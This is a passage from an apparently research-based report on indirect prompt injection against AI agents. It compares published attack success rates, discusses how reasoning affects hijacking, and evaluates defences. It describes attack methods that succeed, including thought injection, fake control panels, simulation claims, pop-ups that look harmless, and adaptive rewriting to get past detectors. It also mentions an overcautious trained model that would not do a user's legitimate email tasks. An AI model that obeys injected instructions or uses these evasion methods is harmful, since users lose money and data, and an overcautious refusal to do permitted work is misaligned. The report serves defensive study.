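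Jia and colleagues don't establish why reasoning has opposite effects. Reasoning may change both how readily an agent accepts injected instructions and how well it carries them out. A run counts as a hijack only if the agent makes a suitable tool call, so a small model that uses tools better when it reasons could be hijacked more often even if it is no more likely to accept the instructions. This might explain some of Nemotron's rise from 6% to 51%.

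Reasoning also changed which tasks were dangerous. A state's chance of a hijack with reasoning off correlated only moderately with its chance with reasoning on (0.61), compared with 0.98 when only the randomness settings changed. A developer therefore can't assume that tasks an agent handled safely without reasoning will stay safe with it.

### What happens inside the reasoning

Longer text alone doesn't seem to explain the fall in $V$. On the banking tasks, $V$ fell by 0.25 when the injected instruction was presented as coming from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Qwen3-8B's reasoning was about the same length in both cases.

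Jia and colleagues suggest that when an instruction poses as the user's, two requests seem to come from the same person, so the model has more to consider than when an instruction openly tries to override earlier ones. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

They also cut the model's reasoning off partway through and had it continue several times from the same point. On banking tasks where the outcome varied, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved about 36% of the uncertainty about the outcome that remained when the model read the injection. This rose to 62% by 70% of the way through. The reasoning therefore affected what the model did next, rather than just explaining a choice it had already made.

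Noticing the injection was not enough to protect the agent. On those same banking tasks, the model discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it was hijacked and in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. In one case, it mistook the injected instruction for a note from the user, hesitated between the two tasks, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account.

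Reasoning can give an agent room to notice an injected instruction, but to resist it, the agent must also recognise that the instruction lacks authority and act on that conclusion. Jia and colleagues found that capable models can often predict a hijack by reading the agent's reasoning before it acts, while weaker models miss many.

All of these results come from AgentDojo and a few fixed styles of attack. The exposure states came from Qwen3-8B running without reasoning, so most of the other models had to continue a history that a different model wrote. Stronger models may behave differently. In a small check, DeepSeek-v4-flash was hijacked in none of 60 runs without reasoning and one of 60 with it, too few hijackings to show any effect of reasoning.

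### Why one run can mislead

Many security tests run each task once and record whether the attack worked. This is reasonable if the same task almost always ends the same way. But in the middle row of the two-state example, the agent resists the attack in 20% of runs from state A, and a tester who saw only one of those runs would label the state safe. Two runs from state A would have the same outcome only 68% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs would identify the more likely outcome about 90% of the time.

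For the Qwen3 and Nemotron models, two runs of the same task had the same outcome 93% to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65% to 94% of the time with it. Jia and colleagues estimate that when Qwen3-8B reasons, a tester would need 3 to 11 runs of each task in three of the four environments to identify the more likely outcome with 90% confidence. The estimate for Nemotron is 17 runs.

Overall success rates are more reliable, because errors on individual tasks tend to cancel out. Across single runs of the whole set of tasks, the rate typically varied by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. This is small compared with the changes in Gemini and Nemotron, but it can hide smaller effects. On the travel tasks, for example, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but in 14% of single-run comparisons it would have appeared to raise the rate.

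### Claude with reasoning on and off

Anthropic has published similar comparisons for its own models in system cards, the safety and capability reports that accompany its releases. These comparisons cover stronger models than most independent studies do, and they use adaptive attacks. Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, carries out the attacks and gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

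Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to partners, compares "extended" with "standard" thinking. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeats some of the same figures and labels the two settings as with and without thinking. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the figures are for the models without added safeguards:

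| Test | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, June | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71%, 36 of 40 | 45.26%, 40 of 40 |
| Coding, June | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 17.44%, 38 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8%, 11 of 14 | 20.0%, 12 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0%, 6 of 14 | 14.4%, 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 6.21%, 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 0.43%, 3 of 14 | 0.39%, 2 of 14 |

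In coding, reasoning reduced the attack success rate per attempt by 60% on Opus 4.8 and by 72% on Sonnet 4.6. It was much less effective against repeated attempts, since Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Sonnet 4.6.

In computer use, the differences were small and didn't all go the same way. On Opus 4.8, slightly more attack attempts succeeded with reasoning on, but in fewer scenarios. With only 14 scenarios, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. It isn't clear why reasoning helped so much more in coding.

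The coding results also depended on the strength of the attack. In the April card, Shade never succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning on and succeeded in 0.1% of attempts with it off, which is too few successes to show whether reasoning helps. By June, the attacker had trained against a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6, and the benefit of reasoning became obvious.

Anthropic gives results for Mythos 5 only with reasoning on, so there is no equivalent comparison for that model.

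### Training or reasoning?

Newer Claude models are much harder to hijack than older ones in these tests, but reasoning explains only part of the improvement. In computer use, 17.8% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, about 45 times the 0.39% that succeeded against the newer Mythos Preview with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on made Opus 4.6 only slightly safer.

Training is the most likely explanation for the larger gap, but some of the gain may have come from Mythos Preview being a more capable model. Comparisons between generations can also favour newer models when the attacker has learned on earlier ones, as in the June coding test, because the newer models may have different weaknesses.

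Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. A ranking like this shows progress, but not whether better reasoning or other training produced it.

Comparing a model's behaviour with reasoning on and off measures only the effect of writing out the reasoning during the task, not the effect of having been trained to reason. The model's weights are the same in both modes, so what it learned through reasoning may still influence its behaviour when it answers directly. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect of writing out the reasoning if developers do most of their safety training with reasoning on.

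Reasoning probably works together with training and instructions. In the study of altered images, longer reasoning helped only after McDonald and colleagues retrained the vision encoder. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped models apply a rule given in the prompt. But reasoning made Qwen3-8B safer and Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable on the same banking and Slack tasks, so any protection must depend on how a particular model has learned to use its reasoning.

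A cleaner experiment would start with two copies of the same reasoning model and train only one to resist injections. Researchers could then attack both copies with reasoning on and off, adapting the attacks to each of the four cases. If reasoning protected only the copy with the extra training, developers would have good reason not to rely on a longer chain of thought alone.

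## How often current systems are hijacked

A company choosing a model for its accounts assistant needs to know how often attacks succeed against the models it can buy, with their training, reasoning and safeguards in place. Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 range from 0% to 91%, mostly because the tests differed in how strong the attacker was and which safeguards were running.

### The Gray Swan competition

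Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers, and published the results in March 2026. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and successfully attacked all 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, at least one attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

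At a rate of 0.5%, attackers succeed about once in every 200 attempts. But Dziemian and colleagues found that successes on every model kept rising roughly in step with attempts.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted better, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect resistance to attacks more than a model's capability does.

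In most scenarios, an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply also hides it, which lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about half of those. Opus 4.5 passed that check only 24% of the time, so its 0.5% success rate implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. When the reply failed the check, the user might have noticed something wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had taken the harmful action, such as making a payment.

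Attackers had other advantages besides knowing the conversation and the target action. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, and the harmful action was always related to the agent's work. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check urgent emails, and the attacker tried to get it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

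Of the 13 models, only Kimi K2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with reasoning switched on. The most vulnerable model was one of these three, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the models differed in many other ways. Dziemian and colleagues later tested a set of previously successful attacks on Kimi K2 in both modes, and 30% worked with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

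They describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less. That is reasonable for attackers as skilled as these participants, but automated attackers have since done far better against newer models.

### The attacks that worked

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Thought injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had the highest success rate at 4.3%. Telling the agent to suppress its doubts or safety checks came next at 4.1%, followed by promises of reward and threats of punishment at 4.0%. The average over all attempts was about 3%, and none of these strategies worked reliably. Thought injection's lead is odd because most of the models weren't writing any reasoning, and the competition can't show how well it works on models that are.

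With small changes, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It combined a claim that the model was inside a simulation with a fake control panel for giving the model orders. All 63 successful attacks using this template came from a single participant.

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded on at least one model and ran them on all the others. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses therefore has good reason to develop the attack on the most resistant model available.

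Attacks that included the exact tool call the attacker wanted were among the best at transferring, at around 30%. *Repeat-After-Me* used the same idea in its images.

### The benchmark built from the competition

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark, which developers use to compare new models. The version from early 2026 has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they transferred well. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

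Models from other developers did much worse. Muse Spark had the lowest hijack rate among them, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and the three versions of GPT 5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any advantage from this difference should have gone to Anthropic's competitors.

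By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Opus 5's hijack rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Claude Fable 5's rate, which The Decoder lists as 2.8% in July, rose to 6.5%. The models hadn't become weaker, so the newer attacks were probably better. The lowest rate in Anthropic's September card was 1.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

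These comparisons depend on which models the attackers had practised on. A model that took part in a competition tends to look worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to that model. The September card leaves such models out for this reason.

Among Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's card for it, although Anthropic also reports there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which matters because companies use such cheap, fast models for repetitive work like sorting invoices. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1.

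Developers differ in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared them around the time of GPT-5.2 and credited one developer with publishing numbers on prompt injection. It also cited an outside test by the company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

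### Fifteen attempts, and many more

If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

$$1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%$$

The reported figure is 2.0%, and the same thing happens with other models:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
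| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, because a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% within 15 attempts. Rounding can't explain the other two gaps.

The better explanation is that success is unevenly distributed across scenarios. Suppose that in four scenarios out of 100, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and that in the other 96 no attack ever works. The average is still 0.2%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would have about a 54% chance of succeeding in each of the four weak scenarios and no chance in the rest, which gives 2.1% overall. The large gap for GPT 5.6 Sol suggests that its failures are also concentrated in a few scenarios.

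Even a low attack success rate can mean hundreds of successful attacks a year on a service with many users. If agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 contains an injection, they face 1,000 attacks a day. At a 0.2% success rate, two would succeed each day, or about 700 a year. At 3.1%, 31 would succeed each day. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, makes a similar point about Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate, since an agent may read thousands of outside items daily.

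Even this calculation may understate the risk, because it treats attacks as random draws from a mix of good and bad ones. A real attacker can test attacks privately and send out only one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Against Opus 4.5, a thousand different attempts would produce about five successes, but a thousand copies of one proven attack might produce 500. The attack would be less effective if the recipients' inboxes and requests differed from those the attacker had practised on, so the real number should be lower than 500, though it could still be far more than five.

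### Coding, screens and browsers

Anthropic also tests its models separately on coding, computer use and web browsing. The September card gives these shares of successful attempts with reasoning on, first without added safeguards and then with them:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.30% / 0.09% |
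| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 90.93% / 18.21% | 19.47% / 15.76% |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.25% / 1.46% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 2.09% / 0% | 0.28% / 0% |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes, which check tool results for signs of an injection before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second program also checks the agent's actions.

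Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, carried out the coding and computer-use attacks. For the second row, Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. The new version succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, with or without the probes. Both versions had trained on the 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, which is more practice than a real attacker could expect. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of real risk.

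Fable 5.1's coding figures mostly describe another model. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 for possible hacking, and when the screen blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first row and about 64% in the second. Every successful attack in the second row came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. The screen may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. But the screen, which was meant to stop hacking, exposed users to more prompt injection.

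The same switching probably explains why Opus 5's rate against the earlier attacker was 0.56% in the July card and 2.68% in September. In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests.

The September card also corrects Anthropic's earlier labelling of some Claude 5 results as "without thinking", when the models were in fact reasoning. Attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 3.57% of the time with reasoning actually switched off, compared with 0.18% with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore helps more in computer use than the older models' results suggested, at least for this model and this attacker.

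Screens remain a weak point on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases with other tools. Opus 4.5 had shown a smaller gap in the competition, with attacks succeeding 1.1% of the time for computer use and 0.6% for tools, while the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 16.2% and 8.9%. This is a little surprising, since models tend to follow typed instructions more readily than words in a picture. Developers may have trained their models more to resist instructions in text than on screens, but neither card includes a test of this.

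None of these figures measures how the accounts office's assistant would handle a scanned invoice. Anthropic publishes separate results for agents that work from screenshots, and the Gray Swan benchmark also covers other developers' models, except Qwen 3.8, on screens. But the browser test mixes instructions in screenshots with those in page text, and neither card has a separate test for photographs or scanned documents.

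### The browser result of zero

In July, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's full safeguards were on. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

The true success rate could be above zero even though no attempt succeeded. The test made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in all. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.23% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out rates below that. But attempts in the same scenario are probably not independent. If we count only the 129 scenarios, about 2.3% of scenarios could be vulnerable and the test might still find none of them.

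A bigger limitation is that, for the September version of the test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. The zeros therefore show that the full system stops strong attacks made for an older model, but not what would happen if an attacker spent weeks adapting to the safeguards.

Even so, resistance to these attacks has improved. In the July test, attacks without safeguards in place succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Safeguards made an even larger difference, cutting the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, or one successful attack.

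### Why academic attacks succeed more often

Many academic attacks on commercial models succeeded in more than half of cases, while developers report success rates of 1% or less, and both findings can be right.

Much of the difference comes from the number of tries, which could reach 1,600 per case in *Repeat-After-Me*. An attack with only a 0.2% chance per try would succeed at least once in 1,600 independent tries about 96% of the time, so a very low per-attempt rate and a very high per-case rate could describe the same model. In practice, failed tries guide later ones, so a search should do better than independent tries, although in some cases it may never succeed.

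The attacker's skill matters just as much. When Gray Swan switched to the stronger version of Shade, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 coding scenarios, with the same 200 attempts each. Benchmarks made of fixed attacks can't reveal this kind of weakness.

Newer models are harder to hijack with the same attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran competition attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Many academic results are for models one or two generations old, so they may overstate the danger from the attacks tested.

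That progress can shrink or disappear when attackers improve too. In the July coding test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, about 13 times the rate for Opus 5. In the later test with the stronger attacker, the Fable 5.1 results imply that attacks succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered, while Opus 5's overall rate was 91%. These figures cover different sets of requests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Opus 5 was still more resistant than Opus 4.8.

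Safeguards also account for some of the gap. Academic researchers often attack a model directly, without the probes and action checks that come with a finished product. On Opus 5, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%. A company that builds an assistant on the bare model would have to add similar protection itself.

The definition of success can raise or lower the reported rates. The competition's concealment rule lowered its rates, while the 2024 study raised its own by counting a click on a pop-up as a success. Counting scenarios instead of attempts also raises the rate. In the July browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts but in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

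For the accounts office, the low figures are the better guide to how often an old, widely copied injection would hijack the assistant. The high figures are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve after studying the system. That attacker would have to avoid detection during hundreds of failed attempts, unless they could get the same software and practise on it privately.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

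Real attackers have begun to use indirect prompt injection, but there is much better evidence of attempts than of harm. The fraudulent payment websites were live, but the payments that Zscaler recorded came from its own test agent, so they don't show that anyone lost money.

The phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants are also evidence of attempts. Showing harm would require a case in which an assistant followed the instructions and a clerk then paid the wrong account.

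Scientific manuscripts provide the clearest cases of real use because some authors have admitted planting instructions for AI reviewers. Nobody yet knows how many real reviews those instructions changed. The 795 reviews that ICML caught show that hidden text can work on ordinary people's assistants, but in that case the instruction was harmless and the organisers had planted it themselves.

In these cases, the instructions were in text, such as the hidden parts of an email or the text layer of a PDF. The attacks that relied on pictures, including those on Comet, Gemini CLI and coding agents, were demonstrations by researchers. Attackers have little reason to make images while text still works, and text is easier to copy and send in bulk.

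The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, because a hijack can go unnoticed. A company that finds a wrong payment months later may blame a clerk or a forged invoice. Investigators would need the exact document the agent read and a record of its actions to tell whether it was hijacked or made a mistake.

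## What defences stop, and what they cost

A company can defend against injected instructions by screening material before the model reads it, choosing a model trained to resist them, checking what the model is about to do, or limiting what the agent can do. Each option has a drawback, such as delays, false alarms or tasks the agent can no longer do. Researchers designed many of these defences for text, and some don't work on pictures at all.

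### Transcribing the picture first

A developer can transcribe a picture so that a text filter can search it. Chen and colleagues tried this on the images from *Repeat-After-Me*. GPT-5-mini transcribed each image, and the main model received the transcript along with the image. They also tried adding warnings to the system prompt and making the image less sharp. The table shows how often the images still triggered the attacker's tool call:

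| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
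| The same transcript, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Surprisingly, removing suspected injections from the transcript helped less than leaving them in and marking the whole transcript as untrusted. This may be because the main model still had the original picture and could read the removed words in it. A developer could withhold the picture, but the assistant would then lose the layout, stamps and handwriting that made a vision-language model useful for invoices. Blurring the picture makes legitimate small print harder to read, along with any injected text.

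Chen and colleagues made these images to attack undefended models. An attacker who knew about the transcript could also target the transcribing model, so the lower figures are probably optimistic.

Transcription works even less well for screenshots. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) transcribed screenshots and other images from eight kinds of attack and passed the text to five existing detectors. The best detector caught 29% of the attacks, and the others caught 7% or less. Some of the attacks were computed patterns with no words to transcribe. Transcription also took 79 seconds per image on average, far too slow for an agent that takes a new screenshot at every step.

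### Judging the screenshot itself

SnapGuard, the detector that Du and colleagues built, makes two quick checks on each screenshot. One looks for unusually smooth images. The software measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, calls this $g$, and calculates its variance over the whole image:

$$\text{variance} = \text{mean of } g^2 - (\text{mean of } g)^2$$

A page with a large plain pop-up tends to have a lower variance than a normal page full of photographs, text and buttons. Two ordinary pages scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. SnapGuard flags anything below 4,450. Du and colleagues chose this threshold so that about 5% of harmless images would be flagged.

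The other check looks for suspicious words. SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with every pixel brighter than 240 inverted. Pale letters with a value of 235 on a white background of 255 don't change in the copy, but the background drops to 0, so the letters stand out. Letters with a value of 250 would be inverted too, and would stay faint. SnapGuard then searches both transcripts for requests for a click or a password, offers of a link, and instructions for the agent to drop its task.

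SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks on average and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images. It took 1.8 seconds per image and needed no graphics processor. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds.

The false alarm rate on harmless screenshots was 14%. If an agent took 20 screenshots during a task and each had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 95%. Screenshots from the same website resemble each other, so the real figure could be much lower on some sites and higher on others.

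### Pop-ups that look harmless

AdaptiveVPI, a November 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, is a much harder test of SnapGuard and other defences. Its attacker knows how the defence works and revises the page to get past it.

The pop-ups ask the agent to prove it is human, sign in again, allow notifications or add a browser extension. They contain nothing openly malicious. The button leads to a malicious file, a fake login form or a page that asks for permissions, but the link's address appears only in the page's code. Combining six pop-ups, three destinations and ten websites gives 180 pages for browser agents and 180 for computer-use agents.

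An attack counts as a compromise if the agent requests the file, types anything into the login form or grants the permission before the defence intervenes. The adaptive attacker uses a language model to rewrite the pop-up in response to the defence's feedback, for up to 10 rounds per page. The attacker can change the pop-up's title, text, button label and background, but not its destination. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then ran each final page three more times.

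The table shows compromise rates for the original pages, followed by the rates for the revised ones:

| Defence | Browser agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% / 92.0% | 91.5% / 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% / 80.6% | 24.3% / 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% / 74.1% | 60.9% / 88.3% |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 90.9% / 95.2% | 36.9% / 69.8% |
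| Average of all defences tested, revised pages only | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The averages cover 11 defence configurations for browser agents and 10 for computer-use agents. Revising the pages explains only part of these high rates. In 16 of the 21 configurations, the original pages already compromised the agent at least 87% of the time, because the defences did not recognise a harmless-looking pop-up as an attack.

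Revising the attack helped most against SnapGuard, whose early success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from its smoothness check, and on browser agents the plain borders around the screenshots were the main cause. The attacker could choose whether to dim the page behind the pop-up, and a small change like this may be enough to get past the check.

The same detectors did well against pop-ups that openly stated the attacker's task. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced compromises of the browser agent from 35% to zero on examples from VPI-Bench. A developer who tested only with those examples would have concluded that the problem was solved.

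Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The rate of compromise by the original pages fell to 0% on both kinds of agent. But the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of harmless versions of the pop-ups on computer-use agents and 76.7% on browser agents, compared with 1.1% before retraining. The researchers give no results for an attacker who revises pages against the retrained detector.

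These false alarms are hard to avoid, because a genuine request to sign in again can have the same wording as a fake one. An accounts assistant with this detector might be unable to use a supplier's website whenever its session expired. The genuine and fake requests differ in the address the button leads to, so a rule that the assistant may enter the supplier's password only at the supplier's known address would stop the fake form without judging its wording.

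The agents in these tests were small open models. The attacks were developed against Qwen3-VL-8B, and the pages that succeeded also worked 84% to 95% of the time on average on models with 12 and 30 billion parameters. Leading commercial agents might ignore many of the pop-ups even without defences, so these rates are little guide to how often the attacks would work on them. But whether a detector flags a page depends mostly on the page, so the same detectors would often miss these attacks on a commercial agent too, and the agent would have to resist them unaided.

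### Training models to rank instructions

Training a model to resist injection adds no separate screening step, and the developer pays for it once. This training usually aims to make models rank instructions by source, as Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers are still working on this, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training frontier models in this ranking.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Another study found that claims of expertise could override the instruction hierarchy, so an injected instruction on an invoice might work better if it seemed to come from an auditor.

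One proposed improvement attaches a learned signal to every token to show the rank of its source, so the model doesn't have to rely only on marks at the beginning and end of a passage. This suits an email or a file from one sender, but a screenshot can contain a bank's buttons beside a stranger's advertisement. A single rank for the whole image would be too high for the advertisement or too low for the buttons.

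Training can also make a model too strict. In *ReasAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a message based on someone's CV. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, replied that it couldn't see any tasks.

ReasAlign trains a model to reason about whether an instruction serves the user's request. Li, Yang and colleagues inserted unrelated instructions into Wikipedia passages that were paired with questions. GPT-4o-mini then wrote reasoning in which it identified the inserted instruction and returned to the user's question. Some of the inserted instructions were harmless, so the model being trained couldn't learn to look only for harmful content.

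They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these examples. When the trained model answers, it writes three versions of each reasoning step, and a second model chooses the best one. On CyberSecEval2, a set of tests in which the outside text often contains useful instructions, the attack success rate fell from 43.6% to 3.6%. The model completed 94.6% of the user tasks, compared with 56.4% for Meta SecAlign. On another test, SEP, the attack success rate fell from 74.4% to 1.1%.

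Li, Yang and colleagues also trained a copy on the same examples with the reasoning removed. Attacks on this copy succeeded 21.8% of the time on CyberSecEval2 and 66.9% on SEP. This is good evidence that training and reasoning can work better together, at least on fixed attacks, and that the benefit doesn't come only from seeing injections during training.

ReasAlign's extra reasoning uses more tokens, and writing three versions of each step roughly triples that extra use. With only one version, the attack success rate on SEP was still just 4.6%, so a developer could get most of the protection with fewer tokens. ReasAlign handles only text. Li, Yang and colleagues tested it on existing benchmarks, and attacks written specifically against it could succeed much more often.

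### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Low attack success rates on existing benchmarks have misled researchers before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none proved robust.

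The adaptive attacks came from four sources: calculations using the model's gradients, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an automated search that kept and varied the best attempts, and a competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the three prompt-based defences are mainly meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks part of the input and tells the model how to treat it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

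One successful attack presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. For example, an attacker could add a line to an invoice saying that the payment system requires the supplier's new details to be confirmed by email first. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

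Nasr and colleagues also tested defences that train models against known attacks, including Meta SecAlign and the earlier StruQ, and found that none of these was robust either.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. A weak defence may still stop someone who copies an old injection into thousands of invoices, but a company shouldn't rely on it alone to keep a determined attacker out of its bank account.

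### Checking which instructions the model will follow

A detector that looks for instructions will find plenty in honest documents. IntentGuard instead checks which instructions the model intends to follow and where they came from. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, describe three steps:

1. The software starts the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads it to list the instructions it needs to follow. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the software makes it revise the list.
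2. The software compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input to find where it came from.
3. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, the software either asks the user for confirmation or hides that part of the source and runs the model again.

The second list is meant to catch attempts to change the model's decision partway through its reasoning. Kang and colleagues also show the model an example in which an injected instruction appears only in the second list.

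IntentGuard was tested against attacks that a language model revised after seeing the target's reasoning. Its strongest result was on web tasks with Qwen3-32B, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.5%. With gpt-oss-20b on the same tasks, the rate fell from 72.6% to 10.9%. IntentGuard raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks, and the model completed fewer of them in only one of four settings, where the completion rate fell from 84% to 81%.

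These results are stronger evidence than results against fixed attacks, but Kang and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their designers' tests.

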